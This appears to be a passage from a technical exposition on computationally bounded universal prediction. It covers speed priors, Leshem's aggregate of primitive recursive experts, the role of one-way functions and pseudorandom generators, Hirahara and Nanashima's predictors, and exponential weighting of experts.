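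Leshem describes the algorithms in Vovk's *Universal Forecasting Algorithms* (1992) as competing with simple forecasting systems over a fixed number of symbols and with a fixed time limit. A user who allows n² time for a source that needs n⁶ would have to start again with a larger limit, and the theorem doesn't specify which limit to choose. Filan and colleagues consider this arbitrary choice the main drawback of Vovk's approach compared with their speed prior, which predicts every measure that a program can estimate in polynomial time but is not itself computable in polynomial time.

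## Can the time limit be left open?

Vovk's predictor requires choosing a polynomial time limit in advance. The simplest way to avoid that choice is to use a limit that outgrows every polynomial, such as n^(log₂ n), which exceeds n⁶ once n is above 64 and eventually exceeds every other fixed power of n. With this limit, the mixture that adds programs slowly dominates every hypothesis that some program computes exactly in polynomial time. If a program breaks the limit on a few short strings, a longer version can store those answers in a table. But after 1,000 symbols this limit allows each program about 10³⁰ steps, and some sources are still too slow for it. A source that needs 2^√n steps exceeds the limit at every length above 65,536 symbols.

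Two other constructions set no time limit. One includes programs of every speed but gives slow ones less weight. The other includes only predictors that are certain to halt, and runs each one until it finishes.

### Dividing a program's weight by its running time

Filan and colleagues define a prior S_Kt by

S_Kt(x) = sum of 2^−|p| / t(p, x) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Here |p| is the program's length in bits, and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to print x on a fixed universal machine. Without the division by t, the sum would be Solomonoff's M(x). Doubling a program's running time halves its weight, as does adding one bit to its length. A 30-bit program that takes a million steps therefore has about the same weight in S_Kt as a 50-bit program has in M. The subscript refers to Kt complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length.

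This weighting amounts to assuming that data that take long to compute are rare. S_Kt gives a total probability of at most 1/t to strings that no program can print within t steps, so strings that no program can print within a million steps have a total probability of at most one in a million.

The guarantee is easiest to see for a single definite sequence. Suppose a program p prints the first n symbols within f(n) steps. That program alone contributes at least 2^−|p|/f(n) to the sum, so on those symbols

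total log loss ≤ |p| + log₂ f(n) bits.

As before, a predictor that guesses the likelier symbol makes at most the same number of mistakes. For a 30-bit program that takes n³ steps, the limit is about 90 mistakes in the first million symbols, and each tenfold increase in the data allows about ten more. If the program takes n¹⁰ steps, the limit is about 230. In general, S_Kt makes on the order of log n mistakes on any sequence that a program computes in polynomial time, even if the polynomial is unknown.

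Solomonoff's predictor would make at most 30 mistakes on either of these sequences, however long they ran. The bound on S_Kt's mistakes keeps growing as the sequence gets longer, so it does not guarantee that S_Kt eventually stops making mistakes.

The guarantee weakens gradually as the source gets slower. If a 30-bit program takes 2^√n steps to output n symbols, S_Kt makes at most 1,030 mistakes in a million symbols. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the bound is n + 30 mistakes in n symbols, which guarantees nothing.

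S_Kt's log loss must grow even on the easiest data. Printing a string x of n symbols takes at least n steps, so S_Kt(x) is at most M(x)/n, as Leike observes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. After a million symbols, S_Kt has lost at least about 20 bits more than M, even if every symbol was a 0. In that case, nearly all of this loss comes from probability that S_Kt assigns to neither symbol, so it does not lead to wrong guesses.

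### Random sources

For random sources, Filan and colleagues assume that the true measure μ is *estimable in polynomial time*. This means that a program can compute, in polynomial time, a fraction that is within a constant factor of μ(x). For every such μ there is a polynomial q such that, for every string x of length n,

S_Kt(x) ≥ μ(x)/q(n).

This is weaker than domination because the guaranteed fraction of μ(x) may shrink as n grows, though no faster than one over a polynomial. Taking logarithms shows that the regret against μ on any data is at most log q(n), which is on the order of log n.

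The proof builds a program that turns coin tosses into samples from the source. It treats the tosses as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and gives each possible output an interval as wide as its probability. Suppose the source produces a 1 with probability 3/4. The output 0 gets the interval from 0 to 1/4, the output 10 gets the interval from 1/4 to 7/16, and the output 11 gets the interval from 7/16 to 1. If the first toss is a 1, the number is at least 1/2, which places it in the interval for 11, so the program can print two symbols after reading one bit.

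In general, some input of at most about log₂(1/μ(x)) bits makes this program print x, so the input has a weight of roughly μ(x) before dividing by running time. The running time is polynomial because the program computes only two probabilities for each symbol it prints and the input can't be extremely long, since a fraction written down in polynomial time has only polynomially many digits. Moving the program to the universal machine adds a fixed number of bits and at most a polynomial slowdown. Both depend on μ, so the constants in the guarantee do too.

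This leads to a bound on mistakes. If the best informed predictor expects L mistakes in n symbols, then the predictor based on S_Kt expects at most

L + 2D + 2√(L·D)

mistakes, where D is its expected regret in natural-logarithm units and grows on the order of log n. For example, suppose D is 100 after a million symbols from a source on which even the informed predictor expects 250,000 mistakes. Then S_Kt adds at most 10,200, or about 1% of the symbols. The bound also holds for any other loss between 0 and 1 per symbol.

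### The cost of computing it

Filan and colleagues approximate S_Kt by running all programs in phases. In phase i, each program p of up to i bits gets 2^(i − |p|) steps. A 30-bit program gets its first step in phase 30 and about a million steps in phase 50. The first k phases take about k·2ᵏ⁺¹ steps in total.

It is difficult to know when to stop the search. After k phases, any program it has missed is either longer than k/2 bits or slower than 2^(k/2) steps. The slow programs contribute little, at most 2^−(k/2) in total. But long programs can be quick, and the only guaranteed reduction in their weight comes from the time they take to read their own bits, so together they may contribute as much as 2/k. This bound is a small fraction of S_Kt(x) only if k is much larger than 1/S_Kt(x), which can be around 2ⁿ. The number of steps is then exponential in 2ⁿ, or *doubly exponential*. If S_Kt(x)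 is 2⁻¹⁰ for some string of ten symbols, computing it to within 10% in this way takes more than 2^20,000 steps.

On a sequence that a program computes in polynomial time, S_Kt(x) is much larger, and computing the predictions takes only exponential time. Even the wrong next symbol has a reasonably high value, because a program can print the first n symbols and then the wrong one if it also stores n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits.

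No algorithm can compute S_Kt to within a fixed percentage in polynomial time. If one could, the diagonal sequence built from its answers would also take only polynomial time to compute. The approximation would have the same guarantee as S_Kt, so it would make only on the order of log n mistakes on that sequence. This contradicts the sequence's construction, which makes the approximation wrong about every symbol. The proof needs no unproved assumption and applies to any predictor with the same guarantee. However, it shows only that the time must exceed every polynomial, while the known method takes doubly exponential time. The mixture with the limit n^(log₂ n) shows that covering every polynomial does not require nearly that much time.

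A user who wants only the benefit of short, fast programs can also use far less computing time. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, describe an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor that runs all programs in parallel and gives each n-bit program 2⁻ⁿ of the computing time. It is competitive with every short and fast predictor, with a slowdown that is exponential only in that predictor's length. A 30-bit program gets about one step in a billion, so running it for a million steps takes about 10¹⁵ steps altogether. The user still has to choose when to stop, which brings back a time limit.

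### Where Schmidhuber's original prior differs

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior in 2002. Up to a constant factor, it replaces 2^−|p| in the definition of S_Kt with 2^(−2|p|), so it penalizes program length twice as heavily. Filan and colleagues prove that this prior also makes on the order of log n mistakes on sequences that take polynomial time to compute.

For random sources, however, the proof for S_Kt gives no useful bound. A typical result of 100 fair coin tosses has no program much shorter than 100 bits. A program of that length contributes about 2⁻²⁰⁰ to Schmidhuber's prior, before the division by time, although the true probability of the string is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The bound therefore allows about 1 bit of regret per toss. Filan and colleagues suspect that no good guarantee holds for random sources, but they leave the question open.

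In return, the heavier penalty makes long programs negligible much sooner. Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential rather than doubly exponential time to approximate, and only polynomial time along any sequence that can be computed in polynomial time. This is consistent with a second result of Filan and colleagues, that no single polynomial limit is enough for all data, because the degree of the polynomial depends on the sequence.

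### Predictors that are certain to halt

Leshem avoids both time limits and time penalties by using the primitive recursive predictors. Their loops have fixed limits, so they always halt. A computer can recognize these programs from their code alone, which makes it easy to list them all.

Each predictor in Leshem's class consists of two primitive recursive functions, a and b, which turn the data so far into whole numbers. It predicts a 1 with probability a/(a + b), or 1/2 if both numbers are 0. In Laplace's rule, for example, a is k + 1 and b is n − k + 1 after k 1s in n symbols. Because the probabilities are fractions, a program can compute them exactly. This restriction excludes little, because we can round a predictor's irrational probabilities more and more finely as the data grow, so that its total loss changes by less than 1.

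The class contains every predictor that runs in polynomial or exponential time, and many that are far slower. For instance, a member may take as many steps as a tower of n 2s, each the exponent of the one below. For n = 5, that number has 19,729 digits. The class also includes standard compression methods, one of which predicts stationary random sources as well as possible in the long run. Trained language models with fixed weights are included too, if their precision is finite and a primitive recursive function limits their computation.

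### How the aggregate combines its experts

Leshem calls the listed predictors *experts* and combines them into one *aggregate* predictor. Loss is again the probability a predictor gives to the wrong symbol, so its total loss is its expected number of errors.

Expert e joins after e(e + 1)/2 symbols, as before, so expert 10 joins after 55 symbols, with a starting weight of 1/132. At every step, the algorithm multiplies each expert's starting weight by exp(−ηC), where C is the expert's total loss so far and η is a *learning rate*. The aggregate's prediction is the weighted average of the predictions of all experts that have joined. For the period before an expert joined, the algorithm uses the aggregate's loss as the expert's loss, so a new expert starts with the same total loss as the aggregate.

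The learning rate determines how strongly the weights respond to past errors. It starts at 1 and falls in stages, roughly as 1/√n after n symbols. After a million symbols it is about 1/724, so if one expert has 1,000 fewer expected errors than another, its weight relative to the other grows by a factor of about four.

The regret proof resembles the domination argument for mixtures. To keep it simple, suppose that all experts are present from the start and that η stays fixed for N steps. Let Z be the sum of all the weights. The aggregate's loss at each step is the weighted average of the experts' losses. By a standard inequality due to Hoeffding, that average is at most the fall in ln Z at that step, divided by η, plus η/8. Over N steps, the aggregate's total loss is therefore at most ln(1/Z)/η + ηN/8, where Z is the final sum. But Z includes the weight of every expert, so it is at least w·exp(−ηC)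 for an expert with starting weight w and total loss C. Substituting this gives

regret ≤ ln(1/w)/η + ηN/8.

A high learning rate makes the aggregate overreact to chance errors, which raises the second term. A low one makes it slow to favour the best expert, which raises the first. With η near 1/√N, both terms are on the order of √N, and Leshem's falling schedule achieves this without knowing N in advance. Adding the cost of the late start, the full bound for expert e, on any data longer than e(e + 1)/2 symbols, is

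regret ≤ e(e + 1)/2 + √N · [ln((e + 1)(e + 2)) + (2 + √2)/8].

For expert 10 after a million symbols, the late start accounts for 55 units of loss, the small starting weight for 4,883, and the learning-rate term for 427. The total bound is about 5,365, or 0.54% of the rounds, and it falls to 0.05% after 100 million symbols.

The bound takes much longer to become useful for experts further down the list. For expert 1,000, it is about 515,000 after a million symbols, which is worse than tossing a coin. After a billion symbols it is about 951,000, or 0.1% of the rounds. If the list is ordered by length, about a billion programs come before a typical 30-bit program, so it joins only after about 5 × 10¹⁷ symbols. S_Kt includes such a program from the start.

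Regret must grow as √N for this kind of loss. Suppose the experts include one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. On a million fair coin tosses, every predictor makes 500,000 errors on average, but the better of these two experts makes about 399 fewer. So for any predictor, there is some string of a million symbols on which its regret against one of them is at least that large. Under log loss, the regret of a Bayesian mixture over the same list stays below a constant for each expert.

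### Why the aggregate lies outside its own class

The aggregate is computable, because at each step it runs finitely many experts and each of them halts. But it cannot be primitive recursive.

Suppose the aggregate were primitive recursive. Then a primitive recursive function could approximate its probability of a 1 to within 1/4, which is accurate enough for the diagonal construction. On the resulting sequence, the aggregate's loss after N symbols would be at least N/4. A loop with its number of repetitions fixed in advance could produce the sequence, so the sequence would be primitive recursive too. One of the experts would then predict it perfectly, and the aggregate's regret against that expert would be at least N/4. This contradicts the regret bound, which grows only as √N.

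The same argument shows how slow the aggregate is. Any program that finishes within a primitive recursive time limit computes a primitive recursive function, so the aggregate's running time must exceed every such limit, including the tower of n 2s, on infinitely many inputs. Each expert stays within some primitive recursive limit, but no single limit covers all of them, and the aggregate keeps adding experts. Leshem claims no practical running-time bounds.

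### A sequence that defeats every expert

Every primitive recursive predictor is wrong half the time in the long run on the computable sequence mentioned earlier. Leshem builds this sequence in blocks, and block k has k³ symbols. To choose block k, the construction takes the first k predictors from a list of all the deterministic ones and searches for a block on which each makes k³/2 errors, give or take at most k². For k = 10, each of ten predictors must make between 400 and 600 errors in 1,000 symbols.

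Such a block always exists. For any one predictor, different blocks produce different patterns of right and wrong guesses, so if we choose a block by tossing a fair coin for each bit, the number of errors has the same distribution as the number of heads. The fraction of blocks that fail for at least one of the k predictors is at most 2k·e^(−2k), which for k = 10 is about four in 100 million. A program can find a suitable block by trying them in order, so the sequence is computable. Each predictor is tested in all but finitely many blocks, and the allowed deviation shrinks relative to the block's length, so the predictor's error rate tends to 1/2. For predictors that give probabilities, the average loss also tends to 1/2.

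An aggregate of these predictors can still do very well. Leshem adds experts to the list, where expert G_k predicts the first k blocks of the sequence from a table and then predicts 0s forever. A finite table is primitive recursive, so these experts already belong to the class, and adding them only changes the order of the list. If they take every second place, G_k joins after 2k² − k symbols, which for large k is long before block k begins. G_45 joins after 4,005 symbols and is correct for the first 1,071,225. The regret bound then limits the aggregate's loss on the first million symbols to about 13,400, or 1.3%. The first predictor on the original list is wrong on between 46% and 54% of those symbols.

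This result depends almost entirely on the order of the experts. The program that lists them has to generate the sequence to fill in the tables, so a predictor that ran this program would make no errors. An ordinary list also contains these tables, but a table is useless if it joins after its last block has passed, and Leshem's theorem gives no guarantee for an ordinary list. The result does show that combining experts can achieve something none of them can achieve alone. Each table is primitive recursive, but the function that takes k and produces the kth table is not, and the aggregate has access to that function through its list.

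A weaker result does not depend on the order. The Grzegorczyk hierarchy sorts the primitive recursive functions into levels according to how fast they can grow. At level 3, running times stay below a tower of exponents of some fixed height, while at level 4 the height can increase with the input. For each level from 3 upwards, Leshem uses a sequence constructed by Di Paola that some predictor at the next level predicts perfectly. Every predictor at the original level has an average loss of 1/2 on that sequence. The aggregate's average loss tends to zero on all these sequences, whichever computable list it uses, because each sequence has a perfect predictor somewhere on the list. How quickly the loss falls depends on that predictor's position.

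### Any class that a program can list

Leshem's method works for any class of predictors that a program can list and run, as long as every listed predictor always returns an answer. Each such class has a computable aggregate with the same regret bound.

Formal proofs provide much larger classes. A program can search through all the proofs in Peano arithmetic and list every predictor that is proved to halt on every input. If Peano arithmetic is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true, every predictor on the list does halt on every input. This class contains all the primitive recursive predictors and many slower ones. Leshem notes that any other sound theory works too, as long as a program can list its axioms.

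None of these classes contains every computable predictor. The aggregate is itself computable, so some computable predictor perfectly predicts the aggregate's diagonal sequence, while the aggregate loses at least N/3 on it. The bound rules out a gap that large between the aggregate and any member of the class, so the perfect predictor is not in the class.

Peano arithmetic therefore cannot prove that its aggregate always halts, since it could then prove the same of the missing predictor. A stronger theory such as ZF, the standard set theory, can prove that both always halt, so an aggregate based on ZF competes with the one based on arithmetic, but it also misses a computable predictor of its own. A user could keep moving to stronger theories, but a program that chose the theories and always produced a prediction would have its own diagonal sequence.

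## Can any fast predictor match the time-bounded ideal?

The polynomial-time mixtures described so far cover hypotheses whose probabilities a program can compute quickly. Some sources are quick to run but have probabilities that are slow to compute. Suppose a program tosses 100 coins and determines all of its output from the results. The probability that the output begins with a string x is the fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible results that produce such an output, and there may be no quick way to count those results.

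A wider class is that of *fast sources*, which are programs that toss coins and print their output in polynomial time. An ideal predictor with unlimited time could use a mixture over all of them, and the usual domination argument would keep its regret small. Whether a polynomial-time predictor can do nearly as well without knowing the source depends on whether one-way functions exist, an unproved assumption that underlies modern cryptography. No fast predictor comes close if they exist, but one succeeds on typical sources if they don't.

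### From one-way functions to unpredictable sequences

A *one-way function* is quick to compute, but no fast algorithm can invert it on more than a negligible share of random inputs. Inverting it means finding any input that produces a given output. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate, because nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from their product on an ordinary computer.

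A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast program that stretches a short random string, its *seed*, into a longer output that no fast test can tell apart from coin tosses. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) defines a test's advantage as the difference between its probability of accepting the generator's output and its probability of accepting coin tosses. A test that accepts 70% of outputs and 50% of coin-toss strings has an advantage of 0.2. Every fast test has a negligible advantage against a secure generator.

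One-way functions exist if and only if pseudorandom generators do. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) outlines how to build a generator in the simplest case, from a one-way function f that maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. We choose a random n-bit string s and a random n-bit mask r, and let b be the parity of the bits of s that the mask selects. If s is 1011 and the mask is 0110, it selects the second and third bits, 0 and 1, so b is 1. Goldreich and Levin proved that if a fast algorithm could guess b from f(s) and r noticeably better than chance, we could use it to recover s. Since f is one-way, no such algorithm exists. So f(s), r and b together look like 2n + 1 random bits, although only 2n random bits went into them.

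The generator prints one symbol, b, then replaces s with f(s) and repeats. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby later showed how to build a generator from any one-way function, including those that map several inputs to the same output.

### A million symbols from a 100-bit seed

Suppose a generator turns a 100-bit seed into a million symbols, and no test that takes fewer than 2⁶⁰ steps can distinguish them from random symbols with an advantage above one in a million.

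A predictor with unlimited time can use a mixture that gives each seed's output a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which limits its total loss to at most 100 bits. Each of the first 100 or so symbols typically rules out about half of the remaining seeds and adds about 1 bit of loss. After that, usually only the true seed is left, and the mixture predicts the other 999,900 symbols perfectly.

A fast predictor does hardly better than assigning 1/2 every time. We can treat its predictions as bets. On fair coin tosses, a bettor who starts with $1 has an average final capital of $1, so the chance of finishing with 2²⁰ dollars or more is at most one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Finishing with that much corresponds to a total loss of at most 999,980 bits for the predictor. Running the predictor and checking its total loss is a test. If this test takes fewer than 2⁶⁰ steps, the chance of such a low loss is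 at most one in a million higher on the generator's output than on coin tosses. So with a probability of about 99.9998%, the fast predictor loses more than 999,980 bits, and its regret against the mixture is more than 999,880 bits.

The diagonal argument needs no unproved assumption, but it builds each sequence to defeat only one predictor. A single generator defeats all fast predictors on nearly every seed, and it may run much faster than they do. For example, a generator that needs n² steps for a seed of n bits can defeat predictors that take n¹⁰⁰ steps.

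The figures above also depend on the limits on time and output length. Anyone who can try all 2¹⁰⁰ seeds can predict as well as the mixture does, although this would take about 40,000 years at 10¹⁸ seeds a second. For any fixed seed length, the number of seeds is a constant, so trying them all counts as polynomial time. In the theory, the seed length n therefore grows, and the advantage of every polynomial-time test must eventually fall below each inverse power of n (1/n, 1/n² and so on). The output can be as long as any fixed polynomial in n. With n³ symbols, for example, the ideal predictor loses at most n bits and a fast one loses nearly n³.

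But a generator with only 100 bits of memory starts to repeat itself within 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and a predictor can then copy its earlier output.

This is consistent with the guarantees of the polynomial-time mixtures. For any one seed, the output is a fixed sequence, and a fast program that contains the seed predicts every symbol. The mixtures eventually include that program, but far too late to be useful. If program k joins after 2ᵏ symbols, most programs that contain a 100-bit seed join only after about 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ symbols. Vovk's predictor, with a description limit of 2 log₂ n bits, can't include such a program before symbol 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. By then it is running about 2¹⁰⁰ programs for each prediction.

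### Prediction by inversion

Now suppose that one-way functions do not exist. If we know the source's program, we can then predict its output. The function that turns the source's coin tosses into the first part of its output is quick to compute, so a fast algorithm can invert it and find coin tosses that would have produced the data so far. We then run the source on those tosses to see which symbol comes next.

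The inverter must choose nearly uniformly at random among all the sequences of tosses that fit the data, so that the next symbol comes up with nearly the right probability. If three quarters of those sequences lead to a 1, an inverter that always found one of the others would always predict 0. Impagliazzo and Luby proved in 1989 that if fast algorithms can invert every fast function, they can also do it with this nearly uniform choice.

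If we don't know the source, we can apply the same method to a universal machine. Let Qᵗ be the distribution of the machine's output after t steps when its program consists of t coin tosses. If a d-bit program describes the source, the tosses have probability 2⁻ᵈ of starting with that program. So Qᵗ dominates the source, and its expected total regret is on the order of d bits, provided t is large enough to simulate the source. Qᵗ is a time-bounded counterpart of Solomonoff's M, and predicting from it is called *universal extrapolation*.

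Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proposed universal extrapolation in 1990, and Liu and Pass credit them with showing that it is possible exactly when one-way functions do not exist. But Hirahara and Nanashima (*Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, 2023) point out that the 1990 paper did not formally define universal extrapolation or include a proof of its central proposition. The proposition is that one-way functions do not exist exactly when a fast algorithm can estimate Qᵗ(x) to within any chosen percentage for nearly all strings x from any fast source. Hirahara and Nanashima supply a proof and use it to build a predictor.

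### Success on typical sources

"Pessiland" is Impagliazzo's name for a world in which some problems are hard on typical inputs but one-way functions do not exist. He considered it the worst of five worlds because it has neither fast algorithms nor secure cryptography. Hirahara and Nanashima argue that it would be an excellent world for machine learning.

Their 2023 predictor assumes only that one-way functions do not exist. (Strictly, it assumes that no easily computed function is hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths, because the predictor has to work at every large enough length.) A fast source generates the data using a secret, such as a key or a hidden starting state, that another fast process has chosen at random. The predictor is given neither process. It outputs a randomly drawn next symbol, and it succeeds in a round if the probability it gives to every event is within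 ε of the true probability. For a secret of s bits, on the order of s/(ε²δ) rounds are enough for it to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ in a randomly chosen round.

With constant factors ignored throughout, the formula gives a million rounds for a 1,000-bit secret when ε and δ are both 0.1. The ideal predictor's total regret of about 1,000 bits averages 0.001 bits per round, so at most one round in ten has an expected regret above 0.01 bits. In the other rounds, the predicted distribution is within 0.1 of the true one by Pinsker's inequality. An earlier method by Naor and Rothblum required both processes to be known, and its formula, s/(ε⁴δ²), gives a billion rounds.

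A predictor that draws its guess with the right probabilities is correct less often than one that always guesses the most likely symbol. If the next symbol is a 1 with probability 2/3, the first is correct 5/9 of the time and the second 2/3 of the time. Hirahara and Nanashima's predictor therefore draws many symbols and guesses the most common one.

The running time is polynomial for typical secrets but can be exponential for unusual ones, depending on *computational depth*, the difference between the log loss of Qᵗ on a string and the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Depth measures how much shorter a string's description becomes when programs have unlimited time. A string of 10,000 symbols is very deep if a 50-bit program prints it after centuries of computing but Qᵗ has a log loss of nearly 10,000 bits on it. Random coin tosses are shallow because extra time doesn't help to describe them.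 The output of a pseudorandom generator is typically shallow too, since a fast program containing the seed prints it. Predicting that output is hard only if nobody can find the seed, and if one-way functions don't exist, a fast inverter can find it.

The predictor's running time is polynomial in t and in 2 to the power of the secret's depth. Fast processes rarely produce deep strings, so the guarantee covers most secrets from every fast process. Ignoring a constant factor, the probability that a fast process produces a string of depth above k is at most t/2ᵏ. For t = 2³⁰ steps and k = 50, this bound is about one in a million. But deep secrets do exist, and on some of them the method may be no faster than trying every possible secret.

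### Success on every fast source

Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, remove this exception by making a stronger assumption. Let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. They assume that, given any string x and any t, a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can find a number between K(x) and Kᵗ(x), up to a logarithmic error at the upper end. This would follow if every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check quickly, were easy on average. The assumption also rules out one-way functions.

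Given it, they construct a single predictor that works for every fast source. The predictor receives only an upper limit s on the length of the source's program and an upper limit t on its running time. As before, success means that the predicted distribution is within ε of the true one in at least a fraction 1 − δ of cases, averaged over the rounds and the source's coin tosses. The guarantee holds for every program within these limits, but the predictor can still fail on unlucky data.

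Conditioning Qᵗ directly on all the data so far means finding random programs that print all of it, which can take exponential time if the data are deep. Hirahara and Nanashima's main idea is to divide the data into blocks and use them in two ways. The random programs can read all the earlier blocks, called the *advice*, and only have to print the current unfinished block, called the *context*.

If the context is ten bits long, we can run random programs with access to the advice until one prints those ten bits, then use its next bit as the prediction. A short program can print any ten bits by copying them from its own text, so this takes at most about a constant times 2¹⁰ runs. Longer contexts require the inversion method.

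Each block starts with new random programs, but Hirahara and Nanashima prove a *chain rule* that limits how much the predictor loses by starting over. The log losses on all the blocks, each with the earlier blocks as advice, add up to at most the loss of Qᵗ on the whole sequence plus about log t bits per block. The programs get somewhat more time on the blocks than on the whole sequence. Longer blocks spread the extra loss over more symbols. A similar rule for computational depth shows that most blocks are shallow given the earlier ones, even if the whole sequence is deep. *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes this as avoiding the deep strings that are hard for every average-case algorithm.

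The chain rule fails if one-way functions exist. Suppose a source chooses a random 100-bit string s and prints f(s) followed by s, where f is one-to-one and very hard to invert. The output takes about 100 bits to describe, because s determines f(s). But f(s) alone takes about 100 bits, and a fast program given f(s) can't work out s, so describing s may take nearly 100 more. Describing f(s) first and then s would then take close to 200 bits in total.

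The predictor has two versions. The first must be given the total number of rounds in advance. It needs on the order of s/(ε²δ) rounds, and its running time is t to a power proportional to 1/δ, so halving δ, the permitted failure rate, roughly squares the running time. The second runs in time polynomial in t for any ε and δ, but for symbols of n bits it needs about s·n²/(ε⁶δ⁵) rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a 1,000-bit source, one-bit symbols and ε and δ both 0.1, the formulas give a million rounds for the first version and 10¹⁴ for the second. Even a predictor with unlimited time needs on the order of 100,000 rounds. Goldberg and colleagues list as an open problem whether one predictor can combine the first version's lower number of rounds with the second's faster running time.

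The faster version starts with blocks, about three quarters of which are easy to predict. It merges neighbouring easy blocks, which roughly halves the number of blocks, and then repeats this on the new blocks. Three rounds of merging reduce 800 blocks to about 100, so about seven eighths of the original blocks have been easy at some stage. The predictor can't directly compute which blocks are shallow, because depth is incomputable. But the proof of the chain rule includes a fast way to estimate the loss to expect on each block, and the predictor compares its own loss with that estimate.

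### Compressible sequences that stay unpredictable

Hirahara and Nanashima also prove a result without any unproved assumption. They cut a binary sequence of length N into short blocks and measure the log loss of the time-bounded universal distribution on each block, given the earlier blocks as advice. The source's *entropy* is the lowest expected total loss any predictor can achieve, even one that knows the source. Fast next-bit prediction to any fixed accuracy is possible exactly when, for every ε > 0, some block length and polynomial time limit keep the expected total loss at most εN bits above the entropy. For a million symbols and ε = 0.01, the excess can be at most 10,000 bits.

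The proof also gives a list of polynomial-time predictors, defined without reference to any source. If any fast predictor works for a source, some predictor on this list does too. Hirahara and Nanashima call this optimal, though they say a large constant factor may make it too slow to use. I would add that the user still has to choose the exponent of the time limit, and the right choice depends on the source. The theorem is also limited to predicting single bits or fixed-length blocks to a fixed accuracy.

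Measuring description length block by block is essential. The seed and the generator's program together describe the generator's million-symbol output in little more than 100 bits. But if the blocks are much shorter than the seed, fast programs that have read the earlier blocks still can't describe the next one in noticeably fewer bits than it contains.

Nandakumar and colleagues show that this difference can persist along a single infinite sequence. They compare the sequence's polynomial-time dimension, which measures how unpredictable it is to fast bettors, with its compression rate, which is the length, in bits per symbol, of the shortest fast programs that print its beginnings. Since the rate may fluctuate, they use its lower limit. The corresponding quantities are equal when there is no time limit, and also under a polynomial limit on memory. Hitchcock and Vinodchandran proved in 2004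 that the polynomial-time dimension is never below the compression rate, and asked whether the two are always equal.

If one-way functions exist, no fast predictor can match the time-bounded ideal, and the gap between a sequence's dimension and its compression rate can be arbitrarily close to 1. For example, some sequence has a compression rate below 0.01 and a dimension above 0.99. For infinitely many n, a fast program of fewer than 0.01n bits prints the first n symbols of this sequence. Yet for every n, every polynomial-time predictor loses at least 0.99n bits, minus a constant, on the first n symbols.

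A generator with a fixed seed could not produce such a sequence, because a fast program containing the seed would predict all of it. Nandakumar and colleagues use sources that keep drawing new random bits, but fewer than one per symbol. With probability 1, the output's compression rate is below its dimension by at least a fixed amount. They also prove a converse for bettors that may toss coins and make rare errors. If a fast source with this property exists, then so do functions that are hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths.

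### Where the assumptions stand

In their October 2026 survey, Goldberg and colleagues rank five learning tasks by difficulty. The hardest is predicting sequences from every fast source, and a fast method for it would give fast methods for the other four. The easiest is labeling new examples slightly better than chance, on average over rules and examples that fast processes generate. No fast method can do even this if one-way functions exist.

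According to the survey, these limits are consistent with the success of machine learning in practice. Trained models exploit regularities in particular kinds of data, but the guarantees in the survey have to cover every efficient source or rule of a stated size. A language model can predict English well and still be unable to predict the output of a secure generator.

If NP were easy on average, all five tasks would have fast methods. A fast method for any of them would rule out one-way functions, but nobody knows whether the absence of one-way functions would make NP easy on average. It is also unknown whether NP would be easy on average if there were a fast way to estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which is enough for Hirahara and Nanashima's 2025 predictor.

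Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, which is an open problem, but proving that P differs from NP might not be enough to show that one-way functions exist. Liu and Pass proved that they exist exactly when time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is hard to compute for a noticeable share of random strings, but nobody has proved that this hardness holds. The main candidates are based on factoring, discrete logarithms and problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A large quantum computer could break many of those based on factoring and discrete logarithms.

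The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the NP logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time, can no longer support any lower bound on prediction. An OpenAI system refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The new algorithms take less than exponential time but not polynomial time, so one-way functions may still exist. The refutation does weaken possible generators whose circuits have a number of logic gates proportional to the length of the seed. We can write the search for such a generator's seed as a 3-SAT problem of proportional size, so breaking the generator can't require exponential time.

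If P equals NP, one-way functions do not exist, and a polynomial-time predictor could match the time-bounded ideal on every fast source.

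## What can a fast predictor guarantee on any data?

Nobody knows whether a fast predictor can match the time-bounded ideal on every fast source. Weaker guarantees need no unproved assumption and hold on every sequence, even one that an adversary chooses. Most of them guarantee that the predictor does nearly as well as the best predictor in a chosen set. Some predictors with this kind of guarantee are fast enough for everyday use, but they may predict badly if every predictor in the set does.

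### Weighting a finite set of experts

Suppose we have K predictors, or experts, and want to do nearly as well as the best one without knowing which it is. *Exponential weighting*, the method behind the aggregate over primitive recursive predictors, is simpler with a finite list. All the experts are present from the start, each with weight 1/K, and the learning rate η stays fixed. As before, the algorithm predicts with the weighted average and multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η·loss) after every symbol, with loss measured in expected errors. *Universal Prediction* (Merhav and Feder, 1998) credits the finite version to Vovk and, independently, to Littlestone and Warmuth.

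For example, suppose three experts have total losses of 10, 12 and 20 so far, and η is 0.5. The first has 73% of the weight, the second 27% and the third 0.5%. If the first expert gives a 1 a probability of 100% and the others give it 0%, the algorithm gives it 73%.

The regret proof for the primitive recursive aggregate gave a bound of ln(1/w)/η + ηN/8 for an expert of weight w after N symbols. With w = 1/K and η = √(8 ln K/N), the two terms are equal, and

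regret ≤ √(N·ln K/2).

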